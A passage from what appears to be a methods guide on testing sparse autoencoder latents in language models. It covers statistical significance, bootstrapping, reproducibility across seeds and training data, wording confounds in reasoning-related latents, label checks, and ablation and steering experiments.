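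The same rule applies to groups of latents, which must not change when the condition labels are shuffled. Groups based on decoder directions or on firing patterns in ordinary text meet this requirement. The researcher can also group latents using her own 600 prompts, provided that she ignores the labels. Two latents may then end up in the same group because both respond to the condition, but this is harmless because a permutation test would use the same groups for every shuffle.

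Grouping latents because they differ in the same direction breaks the rule. Suppose none of 8,000 independent latents differs between conditions, and the researcher combines the 100 with the largest positive differences. Those latents will have an average $z$ of about 2.6. If they are equally variable, noise alone will put their sum about 26 standard errors above zero. Correcting for the number of groups doesn't fix this, because the p-value was already wrong. If she uses the differences to form groups, she has to test those groups on held-out prompts.

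Trying several similarity cutoffs and keeping the one that gives the most findings is a milder form of the same mistake. She should decide in advance which cutoff to use and how to combine activations, or repeat the whole search for every shuffle of the labels.

A significant group result means that the group's combined score differs between conditions, but it doesn't identify which latents are responsible. One latent may account for the whole difference. Identifying individual latents requires testing each one separately on held-out prompts. When a feature is split, the group may differ significantly on those prompts even though no single latent does.

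## Checking that the same latents turn up again

A small corrected p-value is evidence that a latent would differ again on new prompts of the same kind. But every test so far used a single trained SAE, so the p-value is not evidence that another SAE would have the latent at all. A second SAE trained on the same activations from different random starting weights might have no similar latent, and one trained on other data might match the first SAE even less closely.

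### Resampling the prompts

The bootstrap shows how much a ranked list depends on the particular prompts in the sample. For a list of 40 latents from 300 matched pairs, it works as follows:

1. Draw 300 pairs at random from the original 300, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Score and rank every latent again on this new sample.
3. Write down which latents are in the top 40, and the rank of each.
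4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about 1,000 times.
5. For each latent on the original list, report the share of resamples in which it stayed in the top 40, and the range containing the middle 95% of its ranks.

If prompts share templates, the researcher should resample whole templates rather than single pairs. Suppose a latent responds to an odd phrase in one of her ten templates. If she resamples single pairs, she will almost certainly draw some of the 30 pairs with that phrase, so the latent will look stable. If she draws ten whole templates with replacement, she will miss that template with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the latent will drop off the list about a third of the time.

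The bootstrap can't detect luck in the original sample, because every resample comes from that sample. Suppose a latent with no true difference reached 4 standard errors by chance, and the list includes everything beyond 3.66 (a p-value of 0.00025). The latent will stay on the list in roughly 63% of resamples, although it would reach the cutoff with new prompts only about once in 4,000 tries. So the researcher still needs to check the list on her held-out prompts.

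Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a bootstrap for their ranking of latents in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct. Besides the two groups of answers in their permutation test, they had a third, with 367 answers to introspective questions that contained none of the words they were studying. If $\bar{a}_A$ is a latent's mean activation on the introspective answers with those words, $\bar{a}_B$ its mean on the introspective answers without them, and $\bar{a}_C$ its mean on the practical answers, its score is

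$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_B) + z(\bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_C)\right],$$

where $z$ standardizes each difference across the whole dictionary. They resampled the answers within each group 500 times at layer 20 and 300 times at three other layers. At every layer, the top 12 latents stayed in the top 50 in all resamples. Their exact order was less certain. At layer 20, the first latent's 95% range was ranks 1 to 2, but another's was 3 to 22.

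These results probably overstate the stability, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen resampled individual answers instead of whole prompts. Elsewhere in the paper, they show how much this can matter. In 96 unsteered answers to eight prompts, the model described itself as an AI without feelings, or something similar, 87.5% of the time. The 95% interval was 79% to 93% when they treated the answers as independent, and 77% to 97% when they resampled whole prompts.

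### Small changes in wording

The set of active latents can change a lot even when the meaning hardly does. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tested this with 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a sentence like "This is a shovel" and adding up to five adjectives, such as "yellow", before the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone were silent on the same noun after the adjectives. If latents worked like a list of properties, the noun's latents would have stayed active and the adjectives would only have added new ones. The share that went silent increased with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The main results are for Gemma 3 270M, but models of up to 27 billion parameters showed broadly the same trends.

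Some of this loss may be appropriate. In "a yellow shovel", the noun comes later in the sentence and no longer directly follows "a", so latents that track grammar or position ought to change. Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause, since Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce it, lost latents at similar rates. When the researchers applied the same SAE to the residual stream of earlier layers, they found that about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active there. A latent that seems to disappear at one layer may therefore be visible at a neighbouring one.

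In the step-by-step experiment, a change in the set of active latents means little unless the researcher knows how much rewording alone would change it. The researcher can measure this with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of latents active in both sets divided by the number active in either. Suppose 50 latents are active on a token after one wording of the step-by-step request, and another wording deactivates 15 of them and activates 15 new ones. The similarity is $35/65 \approx 0.54$, so a similarity of 0.54 between the step-by-step and answer-only versions would be no evidence of an effect.

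### Training again from another seed

A random seed determines an SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the seed matters by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

Comparing such dictionaries requires matching their latents, because latent 6510 in one usually has nothing to do with latent 6510 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent with a different counterpart so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs chose the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

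For an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained from different seeds, shared only 42% of their latents. When nine SAEs were trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the shared fraction was 30%. The matching method hardly affected the result, since taking each latent's nearest neighbour gave almost the same fraction.

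A convincing label doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear in another SAE. Unshared latents had worse labels on average, but one had a label that predicted its firing with a score of 0.865 out of 1. That latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest latent in the other SAE had a similarity to it of about 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

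Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and with more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. The activation rule also mattered. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this by estimating how often each latent reappears. For latent $i$ in one SAE and $N$ other SAEs, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\right],$$

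where $d_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in the $k$-th other SAE. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than 42% partly because their criterion ignores the encoder, and their dictionaries were also narrower.

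| SAE for GPT-2, layer 7, 16,384 latents | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU dictionaries are the most reproducible but reconstruct worst. JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, looks like a good compromise. Width had no consistent effect here. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

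Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%), and removing them did much less harm to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Their labels were also more likely to describe spelling, with 39% containing the word "substring" compared with 11% for stable latents. But because stable latents are much more common, about two-thirds of the latents with such labels were stable, so a label about spelling is a good reason to check a latent but not enough to discard it.

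### Training on other data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, keeping the model, layer, width and training settings the same. The SAEs trained on less data often did nearly as well on the usual performance measures. For one ReLU dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction preserved 99.3% of the model's predictive performance with 5 million activations and 99.5% with 500 million, although that dictionary has an L0 above 1,200, which makes good reconstruction easy. The best single latent for identifying a given concept was right 76% of the time with the small training set and 81% with the large one.

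The latents themselves agreed much less. In the table, "same counterpart" means that matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same latent in the reference SAE. "Shared" means that both similarities were also above 0.7.

| SAE for Gemma 2 2B | Training activations | Same counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
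| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The looser measure is too weak to identify a feature. In one matched pair, the latent in the small-data SAE responded to the word "average" and the mathematics around it, while its counterpart responded to LaTeX code and mathematical formatting.

Even the stricter figures may be too optimistic for independently trained SAEs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, both latents have the same index, which would be very unlikely in dictionaries of this size unless the SAEs started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues also took all their activations from FineWeb, a collection of web text, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of using a different kind of text.

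More data doesn't remove the dependence on the seed either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random subset will eventually learn the same latents as one trained on everything, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. In practice, at least one of these conditions seems not to hold. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

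### The same subspace in different units

Two dictionaries can have no latents in common and still describe the same part of the model's activations. Suppose the activations vary within a plane. Dictionary A covers it with latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and dictionary B with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. The highest similarity between a latent in A and one in B is $\cos 60° = 0.5$, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Now suppose the request for step-by-step working shifts the activations by 2 units at 30°.

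| Dictionary (invented numbers) | First latent | Second latent | Third latent | Combined shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.31 at 0° | 1.15 at 120° | 0 at 240° | 2 at 30° |
| B | 2.31 at 60° | 0 at 180° | 1.15 at 300° | 2 at 30° |

Each dictionary gives two differing latents, and a list of latent numbers or labels would suggest that the results disagree completely.

Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the instability. They made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane within a 32-dimensional space. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Unstable latents in GPT-2 also tend to lie in the same region, since a classifier trained to recognize them by their directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on another.

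However, that region is large: the unstable latents' directions had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, out of 768. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so overlap between two such subspaces is only modest evidence of agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

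When individual latents don't match, there are better things to compare:

- **The subspace.** Let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be matrices whose $r$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions of the selected latents in each dictionary. The overlap is $\|Q_A^{\top}Q_B\|_F^2/r$, the average share of squared length that one subspace has inside the other. It is 1 for identical subspaces. For 40 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.01. A stricter baseline uses randomly chosen latents with similar firing rates.
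- **The group's effect.** Multiply each selected latent's mean difference between conditions by its direction, add up the results, and compare the totals from the two dictionaries. In the example, both totals are 2 units at 30°.
- **The prompts.** Score each held-out prompt by the summed activation of the selected latents, and correlate the two dictionaries' scores. The correlation has to be within each condition. Across conditions, the scores would correlate simply because the researcher chose both groups of latents to differ.

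The group's total effect is informative only for a short list of latents. Summed over a whole dictionary, it equals the difference between the conditions' mean reconstructions, so any two accurate SAEs will agree on it. If only the subspace or the total effect is reproducible, the researcher should describe her finding at that level and not give the individual latents separate meanings.

### When only one seed is available

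Public collections usually offer only one SAE for each combination of settings, so the best substitute for a second seed is another team's SAE for the same model and layer. For instance, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Llama Scope also covers that layer. These SAEs differ in training data and model variant as well as seed, so a match would be strong evidence, but a mismatch could have several causes.

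Otherwise, the researcher can repeat the comparison with related dictionaries from the same collection:

1. Before looking at any results, choose the layers immediately before and after the main one, a second width and a second L0. Llama Scope has only one L0, so this check isn't possible there.
2. Run both the main dictionary and each check dictionary on the same sample of ordinary text. Match each listed latent to the one whose activations correlate with it most closely. This works across layers even if the directions have changed.
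3. Test the matched latents on the held-out prompts, and record whether they differ between conditions in the same direction. With 40 latents and four check dictionaries, this makes 160 tests, for a Bonferroni cutoff of about 0.0003.
4. If a latent has no good match, compare subspaces, group effects or prompts instead.

Some evidence supports the check with neighbouring layers. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. But Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all its SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement within that collection may partly reflect shared starting weights. A simple test is to count how many matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. If the indices were unrelated, two dictionaries of 16,384 latents would have about one such pair.

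The results for three invented latents might look like this:

| Latent's label | Resamples in the top 40 | Neighbouring layers | Second width | Second L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 97% | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Numbered lists | 92% | Both | No, but three narrower latents | Yes |
| Words starting with "ste" | 61% | Neither | No | No |

The latent for worked solutions is the safest to report individually. The latent for numbered lists has probably split in the wider dictionary, so the researcher should test the three narrower latents as a group. The last latent may respond to a single template and may also be specific to this SAE. If she includes it in her list, she should publish these figures beside it.

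## Telling the condition apart from its wording

A latent that responds to the word "step" could pass every check so far, even though it would also fire on "mind the step". If most of the step-by-step requests contain that word and most of the answer-only requests don't, the latent separates the conditions almost perfectly. Its p-value will be tiny, its activation will differ again on held-out prompts with similar wording, and other dictionaries may well have a similar latent.

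The request reaches the model only as words, so any latent for it will be somewhat sensitive to wording. The latent should still fire on many wordings of the request, and should not fire when the same words appear for another reason. To check this, the researcher has to vary the request and its wording separately.

### Latents that researchers have linked to reasoning

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for latents responsible for reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. They chose ten words that suggest doubt, reflection or exploration and are much more common in the model's reasoning than in formal solutions to the same problems. They then scored each latent by how much of its activation falls near those words, from two tokens before to three tokens after,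 and penalized latents that respond to only a few of the ten. Finally, they selected 46 of the 200 highest-scoring latents by hand.

This method selects latents in a way that confounds the condition with its wording, so the case for these latents depends on the other evidence. In the best steering result among ten latents, amplifying one raised accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition (AIME 2024) from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems. Nine of the ten were chosen because steering them had improved accuracy on another mathematics test.

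To compare the reasoning model with the base model, Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model and ordinary text, then continued training it with the reasoning model, with reasoning text, or with both. None of the 46 latents had a counterpart in the first SAE. After continued training, 4% had one with reasoning text alone, none with the reasoning model alone, and 51% to 60% with both. If these latents only detected words, more of them should have appeared when the base model read the reasoning text. However, a counterpart needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so a word latent whose direction rotated during fine-tuning would count as absent, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge.

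*How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, compares latents under plain prompts and chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts, which ask for reasoning before the answer. It reports that copying a small set of latents from a CoT run into a plain run raised the model's score for the answer. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts from latents that make particular keywords more likely, then ranks them by how well they control the model's reasoning strategy. It reports that accuracy rose by seven percentage points.

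### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether latents like these follow reasoning or its wording. Their paper, from the machine learning conference ICML, covers 22 configurations: 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, six on other models, and two that rank the latents differently. Each configuration went through the same steps:

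1. Take 1,000 passages of written reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text, all cut to 64 tokens.
2. Give each latent its maximum activation in each passage, and keep the 100 latents with the largest Cohen's d between the two groups.
3. For each latent, find the words and short phrases on which it fires most strongly in the reasoning passages.
4. Insert a few of them into 500 passages of general text, in eight different ways. Examples are placing three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting one three-token phrase.
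5. Compare the latent's activation with and without the insertion, and classify the latent by whichever of the eight methods had the largest effect.

Adding up the 14 main configurations gives these totals for the four classes.

| Class | Largest effect of insertion (Cohen's d) | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 614 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 | 12% |
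| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 364 | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that insertion affected 45% to 90% of the latents in each main configuration. With the eight other configurations included, the range is 43% to 96%.

These figures include the weak effects. With a d of 0.2, a passage with the inserted words scores higher than one without them only about 56% of the time, if the scores are roughly normal. Without the weak effects, the range in the main configurations is 29% to 75%. The result also depends on the model. In the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of the latents were fully token-driven.

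Taking the largest of eight effects would rarely produce a d of 0.2 by chance alone, because with 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is at most about 0.06. It could, however, lift a latent with a true effect of about 0.1 past that threshold. The bigger limitation is that a latent counts as token-driven if any one of the eight insertions works, even if the other seven do nothing.

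More seriously, the only control is unmodified text, so the comparison doesn't show how much the latents would respond to three unrelated tokens in the same place. Ma and colleagues compare the methods in only one configuration, where placing the tokens at the start worked best for 70% of the latents. Part of that effect could come from disrupting the opening of the passage.

Inserting a few words can have a large effect on a latent without fully reproducing its response to reasoning. In the same configuration, the median activation was 26 on general text, 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning, so by this measure insertion closed only about a third of the gap. Ma and colleagues describe the average activations (417, 550 and 558) as showing parity, but a few latents with huge activations dominate those averages.

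### Counterexamples for the remaining latents

A context-dependent latent might still respond to a style or a sentence pattern that three tokens can't reproduce. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these latents from each configuration, 248 in the main experiments, and asked Gemini 3 Pro to find out what they respond to. It saw each latent's top tokens and strongest examples, proposed an explanation and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

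- **False positives** are passages without reasoning that follow the proposed pattern. They count if the latent's activation exceeds half of its maximum on reasoning text.
- **False negatives** are paraphrases of the latent's strongest reasoning examples. They count if the activation stays below 5% of that maximum.

The search stopped after three valid examples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the latent as a genuine reasoning feature or not. To qualify, the latent had to fire reliably on reasoning, not fire on other text with the same phrases, and remain stable under paraphrases that kept the logic. Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases.

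Some counterexamples are convincing. Latent 4010 in Gemma 3 4B fires on openings such as "First, I need to" in arithmetic problems. It fires just as strongly when the speaker needs to wipe a table or unlock a door. It doesn't fire on a paraphrase that begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", although the sum is the same.

Other counterexamples are debatable. Several false positives describe how to pack china or paint a room in order, and a latent for planning ought to fire on those. One false negative for latent 13118 is a statement that large multiplications get simpler with patterns such as powers of ten, while a strong example on the same subject works through 63 × 400. That paraphrase seems to have removed the reasoning along with the wording. Gemini both wrote and judged the counterexamples, so it could make the same mistake in both steps.

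The standard may also be too strict for any latent to meet. Because of absorption, even a good general latent can miss cases that a more specific latent covers, and a search with five new paraphrases per round is likely to find some of them. Ma and colleagues could have tested this by running the procedure on latents with a well-established meaning, such as one for French text. If those failed too, the result of zero out of 248 would be weak evidence about reasoning.

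The choice of candidates provides better evidence against a general reasoning latent. Ma and colleagues used two sets of reasoning, one about mathematics and one about everyday and scientific questions. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents for one set were also in the top 100 for the other. Most candidates therefore weren't among the best indicators of reasoning in general, a conclusion that doesn't depend on an LLM's judgment.

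The study also steered the top three latents from one layer of Gemma 3 12B at twice their maximum activation. The abstract describes the resulting changes as minimal, but some are large.

| Accuracy | No steering | Latent 1053 | Latent 0 | Latent 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Two of the steered models scored below that, which suggests the steering damaged their ability to answer at all. These results show that the latents' directions can affect behaviour, but they aren't evidence for or against the latents having a role in reasoning.

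Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents selected by contrast. Reasoning could still be spread across many latents, or a latent could respond partly to wording and partly to reasoning. They also didn't directly test Galichin and colleagues' 46 latents. They used the same dictionary but selected their candidates by Cohen's d, and insertion affected 77% of the candidates from one dataset and 59% from the other.

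### Why sparsity might favour cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect such latents. They model the activation on a reasoning passage as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is a direction shared by all reasoning passages, which they call the cue, and $g$ is the variation between passages. The variation is random, averages zero and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, so each of them gets a typical amount of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. The dictionary is ideal, with one latent for each direction, all perpendicular.

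An L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ then subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of every activation, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue loses little because it is concentrated in one latent. The variation loses much more because it consists of many small amounts. The expected squared length that survives is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

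With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps 81% of its squared length. The exact expression in the proof gives these values for the rest:

| Directions of variation | Squared length that survives |
|---|---|
| 25 | 42% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 400 | 1.2% |

The mathematics is sound, but the theorem's model assumes much of the conclusion. Because $g$ averages zero, the cue is the only thing that all reasoning passages have in common, and the proof doesn't require the cue to be a word. If the language model had a single direction for reasoning, that direction would replace $v_1$ and survive just as well. The theorem therefore explains why SAE training might favor something stable and simple, but not why that would be wording.

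The first theorem also assumes a fixed, perfect dictionary, while a real SAE learns its directions and can give common variants their own latents. A second theorem covers TopK, but its bound is loose at realistic settings. With $K = 50$ and 1,000 directions of variation, it allows up to 86% of the variation to survive. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments.

### A claim that wording isn't the explanation

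The closest thing to a reply is *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which Ma and colleagues cite among the work they question. He, Xiong and colleagues made a better-matched comparison by giving each model the same questions with two instructions, one for a direct answer and one for CoT, and comparing latents at the first step of the answer. They then steered the candidate latents one at a time on training problems and kept those that helped.

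Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at only the first step raised its accuracy with the direct prompt from 24.5% to 73.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.3% for the CoT prompt. He, Xiong and colleagues also report that suppressing the latents hurt performance under CoT prompts, and that the latents aren't tied to particular wording, formatting or verbosity.

The improvement is large, but the average answer also grew from 17 tokens to 83. The latent clearly affects whether the model writes out its working before it answers. A latent that only made an opening such as "Let's" more likely might have the same effect, since the model would continue in that style. Forcing the model to begin with such an opening, without steering, would test this explanation. Both groups could also be right about their own latents, because He, Xiong and colleagues selected theirs by how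 steering changed the answers, while Ma and colleagues selected theirs by activation alone.

### Where labels come from

A label can make a word latent look more important than it is. Most labels come from a latent's strongest examples in a large sample of text. A person or an LLM reads them, with the activation marked on each token, and describes what they have in common. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gave an LLM these examples and asked for a brief explanation and a score, from 1 for no visible pattern to 5 for a clear pattern without exceptions. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o similarly and compared its scores with human scores for 100 latents. For most latents, the two scores differed by less than two points. This is some evidence that the scores are consistent, but seeing only the strongest examples can mislead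 both people and LLMs.

The labeling method can also change a latent's label. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for the latents in many dictionaries, has two labels for one transcoder latent in Gemma 2 2B. The first, based on tokens and their activations, is about words that show contrast or disagreement in scientific analysis. The second is "importance", and it comes from a method that also uses the words a latent makes more likely. This latent promotes words such as "significant" and "major". Both labels could be accurate, one for the text that activates the latent and the other for its effect on the next word.

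A label based on a latent's strongest examples is least reliable for its weak activations. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared individual latents' activations on world, sports, business and science news. For some latents the four distributions overlapped completely, while for others they lay in separate ranges. If a latent activates most strongly on sports and less strongly on business, its top examples will all be about sports. In a 16K dictionary, about 18% of the 80 most active latents for each part of speech were shared by all four parts of speech studied.

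Suppose a latent scores 8 to 10 on mathematical proofs and is labeled "proofs" as a result, but it also scores 1 to 2 on the word "each". In the step-by-step experiment, it never scores above 2. The researcher would report that asking the model to show its working activates a latent for proofs, when the difference comes from a common word in her requests.

She can check a label by testing it on her own prompts. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) asks an LLM judge whether a label fits four texts on which the latent is active and four on which it is inactive. If $r^+$ is the share of active texts that the label fits and $r^-$ the share of inactive texts that it correctly excludes, the score is

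$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}.$$

A label that fits every text scores zero because it excludes nothing. Four texts of each kind give a coarse score, so 20 of each would be better. The active texts should include weak activations as well as strong ones. Active and inactive texts should also come from the same condition. Otherwise, any label that describes the step-by-step condition will score well, whatever the latent responds to. If "step-by-step solutions" fits 8 of 20 active texts and excludes 18 of 20 inactive ones, the score $I$ is about 0.55, and the label needs revision.

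### Testing a candidate against its wording

Suppose a latent labeled "worked solutions" fires on 180 of 300 step-by-step prompts and 60 of 300 answer-only prompts. The researcher can test whether it responds to the condition or to the wording in four steps.

**1. List the tokens.** For each prompt, she writes down the token on which the latent fired most strongly.

| Strongest token (invented numbers) | Step-by-step prompts | Answer-only prompts |
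|---|---|---|
| "step" or "steps" | 150 | 30 |
| A token in the problem | 30 | 30 |
| None, because the latent was silent | 120 | 240 |

The words "step" and "steps" account for the whole difference of 120 prompts. The 30 answer-only prompts all use the same request, which tells the model to skip the steps. This casts doubt on the label but doesn't prove it wrong. Because attention carries information forward, a latent can fire on a later token than the one that triggers it. For example, a latent that fires on the colon in "show each step:" may be responding to any of the words before it.

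The second test is to insert the words where they don't belong. She adds "Step one is to read the problem" to answer-only requests. As a control, she instead adds "Part one is to read the problem" to the same requests, to separate the effect of the word "step" from the effect of an extra sentence.

**3. Paraphrases without "step".** She rewrites the step-by-step requests without the word "step", for example as "Explain how you reach the answer". Someone who hasn't seen the latent's activations should confirm that each paraphrase still asks the model to show its working.

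These changes give four kinds of prompt. The table shows firing rates for the candidate and for another latent that passes the test.

| Prompts (invented numbers) | "Worked solutions" latent | Comparison latent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for working, with "step" | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Ask for working, without "step" | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Ask for the answer only, with "step" | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Ask for the answer only, without "step" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

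She finds the effect of the request by averaging the difference between the two requests with "step" and the difference without it. For the first latent, this is $(0.04 + 0.02)/2 = 0.03$. The corresponding effect of the word is $(0.78 + 0.76)/2 = 0.77$, so this is a latent for "step". For the comparison latent, the effect of the request is about 0.72 and that of the word is about 0.07.

**4. A second set of prompts can keep the task and change the wording.** The comparison latent might still respond to a family of words, such as "explain", "show" and "working", so the new requests should avoid every word on its token list. She could also replace the instruction with two solved problems, showing full working in one condition and bare answers in the other. These prompts differ in new ways, so a failure would be hard to interpret. But if the latent differs in the same direction here too, it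 is unlikely to depend on the words of the original requests.

A researcher should choose the new wordings before measuring any activations. Otherwise, she could make almost any latent fail by rewriting the prompts until it stops activating, or pass by dropping the wordings on which the difference doesn't appear. Reporting the share of wordings on which the difference appears is more informative than reporting a pass or fail.

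She also needs enough wordings for a significance test. To test 40 candidate latents with a Bonferroni correction, she needs at least 11 new pairs of requests. With only 11, a latent would have to differ in the same direction in all of them to be significant.

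## Intervening on the latents that differ

A latent can pass every check so far, including the one on wording, and still have no effect on the model's answer. To test for an effect, the researcher has to change the latent's activation and see whether the answers change.

### Why a difference may have no effect

Suppose the activations have only two coordinates. The request for reasoning raises both from 0 to 1, but the later layers use only the second. Latents with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both separate the conditions perfectly, but only an intervention on the second latent can change the answer.

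Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar division among real latents in Gemma 2. They gave each latent two scores based on the words its direction makes more likely. The input score measures how well those words match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match the text the model writes under steering. Latents with high output scores steered significantly better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. Ranking latents by how much they differ between conditions selects them for what they respond to, so some of the top-ranked latents will probably have very little effect when used for steering.

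### Zeroing a latent and steering with it

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. To set latent $j$ to zero, the researcher removes its term from the reconstruction and adds the same error back:

$$x' = (\hat{x} - z_j d_j) + e = x - z_j d_j.$$

Ablating a latent while keeping the SAE's error term removes only that latent's contribution. Leaving out the error term also removes everything the SAE misses. Delisle and Tan left out the error term and compared the result with a model running on the full SAE reconstruction. This comparison isolates the latent's effect, but in a model that the SAE has already damaged somewhat.

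Steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the latent's direction, which has length 1:

$$x' = x + \alpha d_j.$$

Zeroing is the same as steering with $\alpha = -z_j$ on each token, so it changes nothing where the latent is inactive. Zeroing the latent on the step-by-step prompts tests whether the model needs the latent's contribution to show its working. Steering on the answer-only prompts tests whether adding more of the latent's direction is enough to make the model show its working. Steering is weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because it can create activations that no ordinary prompt produces.

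A large effect from zeroing a latent can also mislead. Delisle and Tan studied the latents that matter most to the model's predictions, many of which are the unstable "tiles" that jointly reconstruct PC1. In four models, removing only the part of each latent's contribution that lies outside PC1 did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution. This is probably because the parts outside PC1 normally cancel each other, and zeroing one latent breaks the cancellation.

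### Latents for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared known and unknown entities, then tested the latents they found. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

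They read each latent at the last token of the entity's name. For each of the four entity types, they computed a separation score, the latent's firing rate on unknown entities minus its rate on known ones. They chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the types, and chose a known-entity latent the same way with the sign reversed. A latent that works for films but not for songs gets a low rank, which protects against many wording confounds. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. As a further check, they tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent fired on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%.

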